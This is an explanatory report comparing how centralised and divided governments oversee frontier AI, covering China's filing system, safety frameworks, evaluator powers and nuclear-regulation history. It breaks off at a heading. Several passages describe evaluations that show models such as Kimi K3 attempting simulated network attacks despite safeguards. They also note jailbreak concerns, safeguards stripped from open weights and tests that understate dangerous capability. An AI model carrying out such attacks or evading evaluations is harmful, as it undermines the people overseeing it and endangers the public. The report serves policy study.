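# Frontier AI safety under centralised state bodies and under divided regulation: China, Russia, the UAE and Saudi Arabia compared with the US, EU and UK

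## What is being compared, and how could one tell which system does better?

Frontier AI oversight is government work to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models, chiefly through cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control. Some states have a centralised regime, which gives one executive body the lead on AI and expects other bodies to follow it. Others have a plural regime, which critics call fragmented, where several bodies share the work and none is subordinate to the rest.

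The four centralised cases are China, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In China, the lead body is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an internet regulator that now also reviews generative AI services before the public can use them. Russia has a presidential commission on AI. Abu Dhabi, the capital emirate of the UAE, has an AI council, and Saudi Arabia has the Saudi Data and AI Authority. State companies in both the UAE and Saudi Arabia also build AI.

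The systems with divided regulation are the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. In the US, the Commerce Department tests models and the security agencies assess cyber risks, while states such as California pass their own laws. The EU has a single AI Act, but the European Commission and national authorities divide its enforcement. The UK leaves most rules to the regulators of each sector and runs an AI Security Institute (AISI) that tests models.

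This sorting is rough. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls China's AI governance "fragmented by design", with at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies holding a stake. *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that a July 2026 law made Russia's ministry of digital development, rather than the presidential commission, the sole AI regulator.

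### Frontier models and the countries that build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached anywhere at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer biology questions and draft contracts. The standard rises quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was a frontier model in December 2025, but by the time the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model of about equal ability, in June 2026, the leading American models were more capable. A model can still be dangerous after it falls behind the frontier, because one that could write a working cyberattack in December can still write it in June.

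In late 2026 the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that both top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 is the other main contender. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on their own set of 206 professional tasks and called Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement. All three developers are American, so the EU and the UK, like the centralised states, mostly oversee frontier models owned by foreign companies.

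China has many more developers close behind. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of companies with competitive models, from Alibaba and ByteDance to a food-delivery firm, against a frontier that is "largely a contest among just three companies". Estimates of the Chinese lag differ:

- Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.
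- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in May 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) implies a lag of about six months overall and four in cyber skills.
- Britain's AISI, as quoted in Import AI (2026), found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months.

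The spread comes partly from the choice of test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 42% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, knowingly or not, so the private result is probably the better guide. CAISI is part of a rival government, but the British and independent figures fall in much the same range.

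None of the top models is Russian, Emirati or Saudi. According to bne IntelliNews, Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the five main Russian models and concluded that four run on top of Alibaba's Qwen. The fifth, GigaChat from the state-run bank Sber, failed fairly basic tasks.

Russia and the two Gulf states have had no home-built frontier models to oversee, so a clean record there is very weak evidence of good oversight. China is the only centralised regime whose developers come near the frontier, so most of the evidence about centralisation has to come from there.

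### Five jobs, three kinds of body

Oversight consists of five jobs. The first is setting rules. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, obliges large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. The second is testing models, above all with dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The third, where required, is permitting releases. Chinese officials do this through filing, in which a provider submits a generative AI service for official review. The fourth is responding when things go wrong after release, as the US Commerce Department did in 2026 when it used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, out of concern that adversaries could "jailbreak" the model, meaning trick it past its safeguards. The fifth is punishing breaches, with fines or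 an order to withdraw the product.

A state can do one of these things well without doing another. In the US, for example, several agencies test AI models, but none has a general power to permit or refuse a release.

A body with "AI" in its remit does not necessarily do any of the five either. China's National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, is a coordinating body that aligns ministries and steers investment in data centres, and the Asia Society notes that frontier safety is not its focus. The CAC is a regulator with legal power to make rules for companies, inspect them and punish them. CAISI is an evaluator. It probably knows more about testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but developers cooperate with it voluntarily and it cannot stop a release.

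Evaluators can do little alone, as the release of Kimi K3 shows. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes reported a joint test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models, completing 17 of 32 attack steps on average on a simulated corporate network, against 28.5 for the leaders. But it completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The institutes could only publish these findings. Once weights are public, anyone who runs the model on their own machines can remove its safeguards, and no regulator can recall the copies.

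The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, in which the people who know how to test frontier models are not the people with the power to act on the results. If that is right, the number of bodies matters less than whether any one of them has both the expertise and the power.

### Frontier safety and content control

Content control is the set of rules on what a model may say, including rules on political, moral and illegal content. Frontier safety is the prevention of severe harm. Both can require a model to refuse requests. A refusal to discuss a political leader is content control. A refusal to explain how to culture a pathogen also restricts what the model says, but it belongs to frontier safety because its purpose is to prevent mass casualties.

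A regime can be strict on either banned opinions or dangerous capabilities and lax on the other, because checking for them takes different skills and addresses different fears. An official can check a model for banned opinions with a list of questions and someone to read the answers. Testing whether it can break into a company's systems takes a simulated network, specialists to build it and a large computing budget. A government worried about dissent will fund the opinion checks first. In China, the internet regulator and the propaganda apparatus are directly linked through Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department.

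GLM-5.2's safeguards are uneven, even within frontier safety. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests CAISI gave it, but none of ten tasks that involved building software exploits without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. The comparison somewhat favours the American models, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, whereas the American models had their developers' extra filters switched on. Z.ai's hosted service may refuse more. The results also don't show what Chinese officials had checked.

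Beijing does recognise frontier risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2025, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as well as loss of control, though listing these risks officially falls some way short of testing for them.

The American pattern is closer to the reverse. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for testing models' cyber capabilities and largely left out misinformation and bias. American testing still covers some content, since CAISI's remit includes looking for "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems.

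### The Seoul commitments and what a safety framework contains

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises by companies, are the nearest thing to a common standard across both groups of states. The British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 that 16 firms had agreed to them. Most were American, but they included China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and two Emirati organisations, the technology group G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Four more joined later: 01.AI and MiniMax from China, and Magic and Nvidia from the United States. The UK government last added names in February 2025. No Russian or Saudi company signed, and neither did DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

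The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training; to set thresholds for intolerable risk; and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each also agreed to draw on its home government's views, as appropriate, when setting the thresholds, and to share with that government details too sensitive to publish. The pledge is voluntary, and nobody enforces it. By December 2025, only G42 among the five Chinese and Emirati signatories had published a framework.

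A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. The developer starts with a scenario for harm, such as a novice using a model to make a known pathogen, derives a capability threshold from it, and tests how close its models are to that threshold. Crossing the threshold triggers both tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights and limits on what users can get the model to do. OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High", which requires safeguards before release, and "Critical", which requires them while the model is still in development.

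Frameworks differ a good deal in rigour. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve included limits on deployment, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. This is a serious gap, because a test that misses some of those abilities can make a dangerous model appear to be below the threshold. G42's framework covers biological threats and offensive hacking but not loss of control.

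Some of these promises are now requirements. California's law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

### Measuring speed and strength

Measuring each regime's oversight is a better way to compare them than counting disasters, because severe harms are rare and models are used across borders. An attack in Britain, for example, might rely on weights that a Chinese company published and an American host served.

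Speed is the time from a trigger to a binding duty or an official test. The trigger may be a model's release, evidence of a new dangerous capability, or an incident. Voluntary pledges and new rules on political content do not count as the end point.

Counting the days from a model's release to its published test takes care even in simple cases. The test of Kimi K3 appeared seven days after the model's release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after release, but it cites a stock-market value from 17 July, so the published version took at least 31 days. Tests done before release have negative values on this measure. The June 2026 order invites American developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

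The Chinese lag also makes it harder to compare how quickly the two countries regulate. If Chinese developers reach a given capability seven months after American ones, officials in Beijing have seven months' warning of what it looks like. A Chinese rule adopted on the same day as an American one therefore comes earlier relative to what each country's own models can do.

Strength has five parts, and CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows how they apply to a single test.

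| Part of strength | Question | CAISI on GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which severe harms does the oversight cover? | Cyber and biology; no tests for chemical weapons or loss of control |
| Access | How much of the model can the tester examine, and when? | Full weights, but only after release |
| Power to stop a release | Can the body delay or block the model? | None |
| Independence | Does the body answer to the developer or its backers? | Separate from Z.ai, but part of a rival government |
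| Publication | Can outsiders read the results? | Yes, with scores and methods |

These do not combine into one score, and some conflict with each other. The June order provides for a classified benchmark, which may give testers earlier access to American models while hiding the danger threshold from everyone else. Publication is also easy to stop. The Asia Society notes that officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public evaluation reports while the order took effect, although the reports on the two Chinese models came out the following month.

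## Why might one body be faster than many, or miss more?

Political scientists and economists have argued for decades about whether a government handles a problem better with one agency or several. Their examples come from nuclear power, weapons buying and economic planning, but the arguments apply fairly directly to AI.

### Vetoes, gaps and responsibility

The usual case for a single body is that fewer people can block it. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed this idea into a theory of "veto players" in a 1995 article, *Decision Making in Political Systems*. A veto player is a person or group, such as a chamber of parliament, that has to agree before the status quo can change. Change becomes harder as veto players multiply, and Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that it also becomes harder as their aims move further apart. Three ministries that want the same thing may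 therefore act about as fast as one, but even two may never act if they disagree.

A government that can adopt a rule in a month can drop it just as quickly, so a company may not build an expensive testing team to comply with it. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* sets out the standard view that states with many veto players are better at committing to policies but worse at adapting them, though it adds that scholars mostly take this trade-off for granted. Tsebelis doesn't claim that either kind of system is better. Because AI capabilities change within months, the ability to adapt is probably worth more than usual.

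The effect of a veto also depends on what happens if nobody acts, so the same number of vetoes can make one country permissive and another strict. If a company may release a model unless the government stops it, each extra veto over government action favours release, but if the company needs permission first, each extra veto over that permission favours delay.

A second argument for one body is that it leaves no gaps between mandates. The Senate Committee on Government Operations, in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), quotes President Nixon's complaint that scattered responsibility made it "extremely difficult to launch a coordinated attack on complex problems". But a single body's mandate can also leave gaps. In the 1960s, critics asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then the American nuclear regulator, to address the warm water that power plants discharged into rivers, which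 could harm fish. The AEC refused, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let it regulate only radiation hazards, and the Justice Department and the federal courts agreed. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recounts in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2010) that the AEC also opposed bills to widen its powers unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions. It feared that nuclear power would otherwise lose business.

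Having one body also doesn't guarantee speed. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%. Over the same period, the average time to get a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. A lack of qualified people caused much of the delay, and larger, more complex reactor designs added to it.

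The third argument is that responsibility is clearer when one body is in charge, because several agencies can each blame the others. This helps only if somebody outside the body can find out what went wrong and penalise it. If the body answers only to a president or a ruling party, they may be the only ones who can do so.

### Redundancy and capture

The classic defence of overlapping agencies is the political scientist Martin Landau's 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It opens with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate, and Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they have a lot of spare capacity.

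The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) explains that adding spare components is usually much cheaper than making each one perfect. Governments tend to remove duplication instead. Under Robert McNamara, the Pentagon adopted a budgeting system meant to expose duplicate weapons projects and replace them with a single best solution.

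Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's warning that nobody could detect error in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". If a single laboratory tests a model and finds it harmless, officials have nothing to compare the result with. If a second laboratory reaches a different answer, they at least know that one of the two is wrong.

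Several bodies are also harder to capture than one, where capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In May 1969, when the US Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) radiation limits for nuclear plants came under criticism, Minnesota ordered a plant under construction to keep its radioactive discharges to about 3% of what the AEC allowed. Two years later the AEC proposed cutting permissible levels by a factor of about 100, partly to reassure the public. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery" of a new law requiring environmental reviews.

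An extra check can make a standard stricter without making it better. The court changed what the AEC did, but it is less clear that Minnesota's limits made anyone much safer. Most plants already released less than 3% of the permitted amount in liquids and less than 1% in gases, and most radiation experts thought the remaining risk was small.

### The Sah–Stiglitz model

People who judge projects reject some good ones and accept some bad ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compare how two extreme ways of arranging reviewers affect these mistakes. In a "hierarchy", a project needs approval at every level. In a "polyarchy", several units decide separately, and the project goes ahead if any of them accepts it. Three independent agencies that each hold a veto over a release form a hierarchy in this sense, so a hierarchy is not necessarily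 a centralised regime.

Suppose that one check passes an unsafe AI model with probability 0.2 and a safe one with probability 0.9. (These numbers are purely for illustration.) If three independent checks must all approve, the probabilities multiply:

- An unsafe model passes with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008.
- A safe model passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

If any one approval is enough, a model is blocked only when all three checks reject it. Each check rejects an unsafe model with probability 0.8, so all three reject it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and it gets through with probability 0.488. Each check rejects a safe model with probability 0.1, so a safe model gets through with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.999.

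Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees, which approve a project when enough members agree. If at least two of three members must agree, an unsafe model passes with probability 0.104 and a safe one with probability 0.972. The last two columns of the table show the results of each rule for 100 models, ten of which are unsafe.

| Rule | Unsafe model passes | Safe model passes | Unsafe models released (of 10) | Safe models blocked (of 90) |
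|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.200 | 0.900 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| All three must approve | 0.008 | 0.729 | 0.1 | 24.4 |
| Any one approval suffices | 0.488 | 0.999 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Two of three must approve | 0.104 | 0.972 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Going from one check to three therefore cuts unsafe releases by a factor of 25 if all three must approve, but more than doubles them if any one approval is enough. A developer who can choose the most lenient of three countries and then publish the model's weights worldwide needs only one approval, even if each country is fairly careful.

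The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Requiring all three approvals instead of two blocks about 22 more safe models and stops about one more unsafe one. That is worth doing only if releasing an unsafe model does more than about 23 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. The ratio is probably lower than that for a model that is merely rude or unreliable, but it could be far higher for one that could help somebody cause mass deaths.

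All of this assumes that the checks fail independently. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, warned that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact", in a paper quoted by the blog Farnam Street. For instance, three agencies might all rely on the developer's own test results. If they do so in one case out of ten, and always agree in those cases, the chance that an unsafe model passes all three rises from 0.008 to 0.027. If they always do so, the chance returns to 0.2, and the second and third agencies catch nothing that the first misses.

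Reviewers may also check less carefully because they expect others to catch the problem. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticises earlier work for treating agencies' behaviour as fixed and so ignoring such collective action problems. In the example, if three reviewers each become careless enough to pass an unsafe model with probability 0.6, the probability that all three pass it is 0.216, slightly higher than with one careful reviewer.

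More checks need not take much more time if they run in parallel. If each review takes 30 days, three in a row take 90, while three at once take 30. Real reviews vary in length, and parallel ones finish only when the slowest does. If each is equally likely to take 20, 30 or 40 days, the last of three finishes after about 37 days on average. But parallel reviews can mean more work. Reviewers working in sequence can stop at the first rejection, so an unsafe model needs only 1.24 reviews on average instead of three. A government short of skilled testers might have good reason to accept the longer delay of sequential reviews.

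### When the regulator is also the promoter

A body has a promoter-regulator conflict when it, or its head, regulates a technology while also promoting or profiting from it. Centralised regimes are more exposed to this conflict because one body often does both jobs. However, the two best-known cases are American, so dividing regulation among several agencies is no protection if one of them does both jobs.

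When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of both encouraging the industry and keeping it safe. The AEC spent most of the money on encouragement. In 1969, regulation received $9 million of the $239 million that the agency spent on civilian reactor development and regulation combined, or 3.8%. By 1974 the share had reached 14%, which the Senate Committee on Government Operations still considered weak for such a fast-growing industry.

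The conflict affected safety research as well. As reactors grew, engineers worried that a broken pipe could drain the cooling water and that the core would then melt through the building meant to contain it. Preventing this depended on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested at realistic scale. The AEC planned a reactor to test it but, according to the NRC, diverted money from that project to the breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses. The AEC's chairman called the breeder a national priority.

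In small preliminary experiments in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the original coolant, without reaching the core. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information about them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, it was asking the White House to back the breeder reactor, and electricity companies were pressing it for faster licences.

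The experiments did not prove that real reactors were unsafe, because the model core was nine inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor, and differed in other ways too. After 135 days of public hearings, the AEC made only small but important changes to its interim rules. Its engineers may have been broadly right about the reactors, but the agency was a poor judge of whether anyone else needed to know, because it had a breeder programme to protect.

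President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975, the NRC to regulate and the Energy Research and Development Administration to develop technology. The reform also centralised some work, because the second agency took over energy research from other parts of the government. The Senate committee insisted that the regulator have its own safety researchers. The original bill would have left it dependent on outside contractors and the development agency's staff.

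The committee also found a weakness inside the regulatory division. An internal AEC study had called the protection of bomb-usable material in private hands "entirely inadequate", and one reason given was that it got less attention than reactor safety. The Senate bill therefore put the two under directors of equal rank. A regulator that handles both political content and dangerous AI capabilities could similarly neglect one of them.

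Separation did not prevent accidents. In March 1979, four years after the split, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC's *Our History* records that the agency then put much more weight on operator training and on small equipment failures that can grow into severe accidents.

The second case is the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which from 1982 both collected the government's income from offshore oil and regulated the safety of drilling. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the national commission that investigated the disaster as saying that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation. The agency also lacked money, expertise and adequate rules, so the conflict of interest was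 not solely to blame.

The Interior Department replaced the MMS with a new agency and separated safety from revenue within it. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports that the commission's two chairmen thought this did not go far enough, because all the divisions still answered to the same official. The Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) describes the creation of the Mine Safety and Health Administration as an earlier case of separating safety oversight from resource development.

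There is a case for having one body both promote and regulate a technology. The people who build a technology usually understand it best, and they have a reason to avoid a disaster that could end their industry. The AEC, for example, required backup equipment and cautious assumptions in reactor designs. But a promoter may also lack expertise, as the MMS did, and it can win public confidence for a while by hiding bad results.

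Much then depends on who is in charge. James Schlesinger took over the AEC in the summer of 1971, accepted the court's ruling on environmental reviews within weeks and told the industry in October not to expect the agency to fight its battles. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz found in a model of appointments that managers' quality varies more over time in a centralised system. A very able leader does more good in such a system, and presumably a bad one does more damage.

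### Why a powerful centre may not hear bad news

An official who reports a failure risks being blamed for it. The risk is greater when one centre controls careers and budgets, and the official may then have nobody else to tell. If a warning has to pass through several levels, anyone on the way can stop it, as with a project in a Sah–Stiglitz hierarchy. If each of four officials passes a warning on with probability 0.8, it reaches the top with probability 0.41. With three separate chains like this, at least one warning arrives with probability 0.79.

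There is some evidence from China that fear keeps officials from speaking up. *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) describes how leaders in the reform era purged and demoted fewer people whose proposals lost, after which officials argued for their ideas more forcefully. This is only partial support, because admitting that a project has failed is harder than arguing for a new one. But it suggests that a centralised state can get better information by punishing officials less, without giving up any power.

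Agencies in plural systems also hide things, as the AEC did, but it couldn't keep the Idaho results secret for long. Once they came out, an independent group of scientists attacked the interim rules, researchers at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of their doubts, and the agency had to hold public hearings.

### Fragmented authoritarianism

A state with one formal centre may still not act as a single body. In a 1988 study of China, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg called this "fragmented authoritarianism", as Brødsgaard recounts in *Fragmented authoritarianism or integrated fragmentation*. In their account, authority below the very top is split among ministries, provinces and other bodies that need each other's agreement but cannot give each other orders, so they bargain. Some also had funds outside the central budget, which made it easier to ignore Beijing. In Tsebelis's terms,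 such a state has many veto players, regardless of its constitution.

A ruler may even want a divided bureaucracy. Ma argues in *Guardians and Gridlocks* that autocrats give such a bureaucracy control over resources to make their promises to share power believable. The division makes it harder for the ruler to override the bureaucracy later.

Lieberthal and Lampton acknowledge that the original evidence comes overwhelmingly from economic agencies, one of six clusters of the Chinese state, and that no foreign scholar had systematic access to serving ministers. It also predates Xi Jinping, who has strengthened central control since 2012. In *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism*, Lim (2021) examined one of Xi's main projects, the merging of military and civilian industry. Xi set up and chaired a central commission for it in 2017, but the economic planners, the managers of state companies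 and the military still seemed to want different things. Lim could not say whether the fragmented authoritarianism model had stopped applying. In AI, Bartley sees a growing challenge to the model as the Party treats the technology as a security matter and asserts control from above.

### Predictions

The arguments lead to different expectations about AI, and the record can count against each of them.

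- If vetoes set the pace, centralised regimes should impose binding duties sooner after their own developers reach a dangerous capability. They should also relax those duties sooner when priorities change.
- If fragmented authoritarianism still describes China, it should be fast only where the top leadership has made something a priority. Other frontier rules should stall between ministries for about as long as they do in Washington or Brussels.
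- If redundancy works, plural regimes should have recorded cases in which a second tester caught something that the developer or the first tester had missed. Such cases should be rare where every agency relies on the developer's own results.
- If promoter-regulator conflict is serious, bodies that both build and police AI should spend little on testing and should rarely delay a state-backed model or publish a bad result about one.
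- If officials hide bad news from a powerful centre, serious faults in models from centralised regimes should come to light mainly through foreign testers, independent researchers and leaks. A lack of official reports would then be no evidence that the models are safe.

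## How does China approve an AI model, and how much of the power lies with the Cyberspace Administration?

A company needs clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and no other Chinese body has comparable power over AI releases. But the clearance mostly concerns the content the chatbot produces. Other ministries control research funds, industrial standards and policing, and none of them is clearly responsible for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

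### One office with two names

The CAC is both a government regulator and, under the name Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, an office serving a Communist Party body whose members outrank most ministers. Its website carries both names.

Xi Jinping used to chair that commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* calls this "a quite direct line to real power". The Asia Society also expects the CAC's assessments of AI threats to reach the top leadership quickly. If so, officials along the way are less likely to stop a warning from the CAC than one from most other parts of the Chinese state. But the CAC's staff can only report threats they know how to look for, and they have spent most of their time on online speech.

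Over the past five years the CAC has led work on China's binding rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. According to Sheehan, the main motive was "content security", the worry that algorithms would disrupt existing controls on what people read and post. In the last two years or so the CAC has also taken up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Two subordinate bodies do much of the technical work: TC260, a committee that writes cybersecurity standards, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency team.

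Most of the CAC's visible activity in 2026 is still about content and consumers. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes a rise in enforcement to labelling requirements and new sector-specific rules. In April the CAC published draft rules on digital avatars. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes these rules as protecting people's likeness, reputation and personal information.

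### The ministries that share the field

| Body | What it does in AI | Limits on its role in frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Coordinates ministries, plans investment, leads the "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy | Not a technical agency |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Sets industry standards, co-signs CAC rules, runs institutes that test and certify | Does not run the filing system |
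| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on science, funds large projects | Mostly indirect role in domestic AI rules since 2023 |
| Ministry of Public Security | Polices network security and cybercrime | Enforces laws; does not specialise in model testing |
| Ministry of State Security | Takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities | An intelligence service with a narrow interest in models |

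According to Sheehan, ChatGPT's debut alarmed China's top leaders, who had just spent two years cracking down on technology companies and now saw a wide gap with the United States. They apparently told the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Beijing never announced this, and outsiders don't seem to know exactly how the coordination works. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group, but could not confirm it.

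Public documents offer some evidence of the change. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has been listed second, after the CAC, on important AI regulations. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, the rules behind the filing system, also became milder around then. The CAC's April 2023 draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. The July 2023 version, which the CAC issued with the NDRC and five other bodies, requires "effective measures" to improve the data. The NDRC may not have caused the softening, since companies and scholars had also objected to the draft.

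The CAC also lost some influence over data policy. A National Data Administration opened under the NDRC in 2023 to promote the use of data, whereas the CAC had concentrated on regulating it. Its first director came from the CAC, perhaps as a compromise. Other responsibilities have moved between ministries that don't answer to the CAC. The science ministry led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews in sensitive fields such as AI, but MIIT was in charge by the time the final regulation came out in 2025. When Beijing considered creating an AI safety institute in 2024, several parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it, and the result was an association of existing institutions, CnAISDA.

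Sheehan warns that these turf wars are hard to follow from outside and that parts of the account are informed speculation. The Asia Society reaches a compatible conclusion, that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". If a Chinese laboratory found that its new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the CAC could refuse the filing, but it has published no threshold for such a case. MIIT's institutes might be able to test the model but could not block it. The security ministries could presumably intervene, though no public procedure defines when they should.

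The older picture of a fragmented Chinese state fits frontier safety quite well but fits content control badly, because the CAC clearly leads on content and has a working procedure and the leadership's support. The security ministries publish little, though, so they may test models in ways that outsiders can't see.

### How a filing works

The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to generative AI services for the public in mainland China. Providers must file if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a stock phrase in Chinese internet law for services that could shape what many people think or help them to organise. A general chatbot nearly always qualifies. The test concerns a service's influence on the public, so a model's skill at biology or hacking does not affect whether its provider has to file.

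A filing goes through four stages:

1. The provider assesses its own training data, model and safeguards, and writes a report.
2. It submits the report to the cyberspace office of its province, with supporting material such as its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials check the documents and try out the service with questions of their own.
3. If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the application to the CAC in Beijing, which can test again and ask for changes.
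4. The CAC issues a filing number and publishes it. The provider must then display the model's name and number prominently in its product.

The Asia Society calls filing the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI services in China, although the Chinese word for it, *bei'an*, literally means putting something on record. A provider whose application fails cannot lawfully open the service to the public until it has fixed the faults and applied again successfully. The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision. If a company launches without clearance, officials can warn it, order it to correct the breach and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Heavier penalties come from other laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

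An application that only calls a model somebody else has already filed has a lighter route. Its provider registers with the local cyberspace office and doesn't go through the central review. Shanghai had registered 211 services by 3 August 2026, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026).

The CAC publishes national totals every two months. Its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), counts 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives the additions for March and April, and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for May and June, along with the mid-year totals. The other figures in the table come from adding and subtracting these.

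| Period in 2026 | Services newly filed | Total filed | Applications newly registered | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | 72 | 868 | 49 | 530 |
| May–June | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| July–August | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| September–October | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

By autumn the CAC was completing a little over two filings a day. The provinces do much of the work, so this pace doesn't show that the reviews are careless. But it seems very unlikely that each one includes anything like the simulated network attack that the British and American institutes ran on Kimi K3. The notice also doesn't say how many applications were refused or abandoned, so it is impossible to tell how strict the review is.

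### What escapes the filing system

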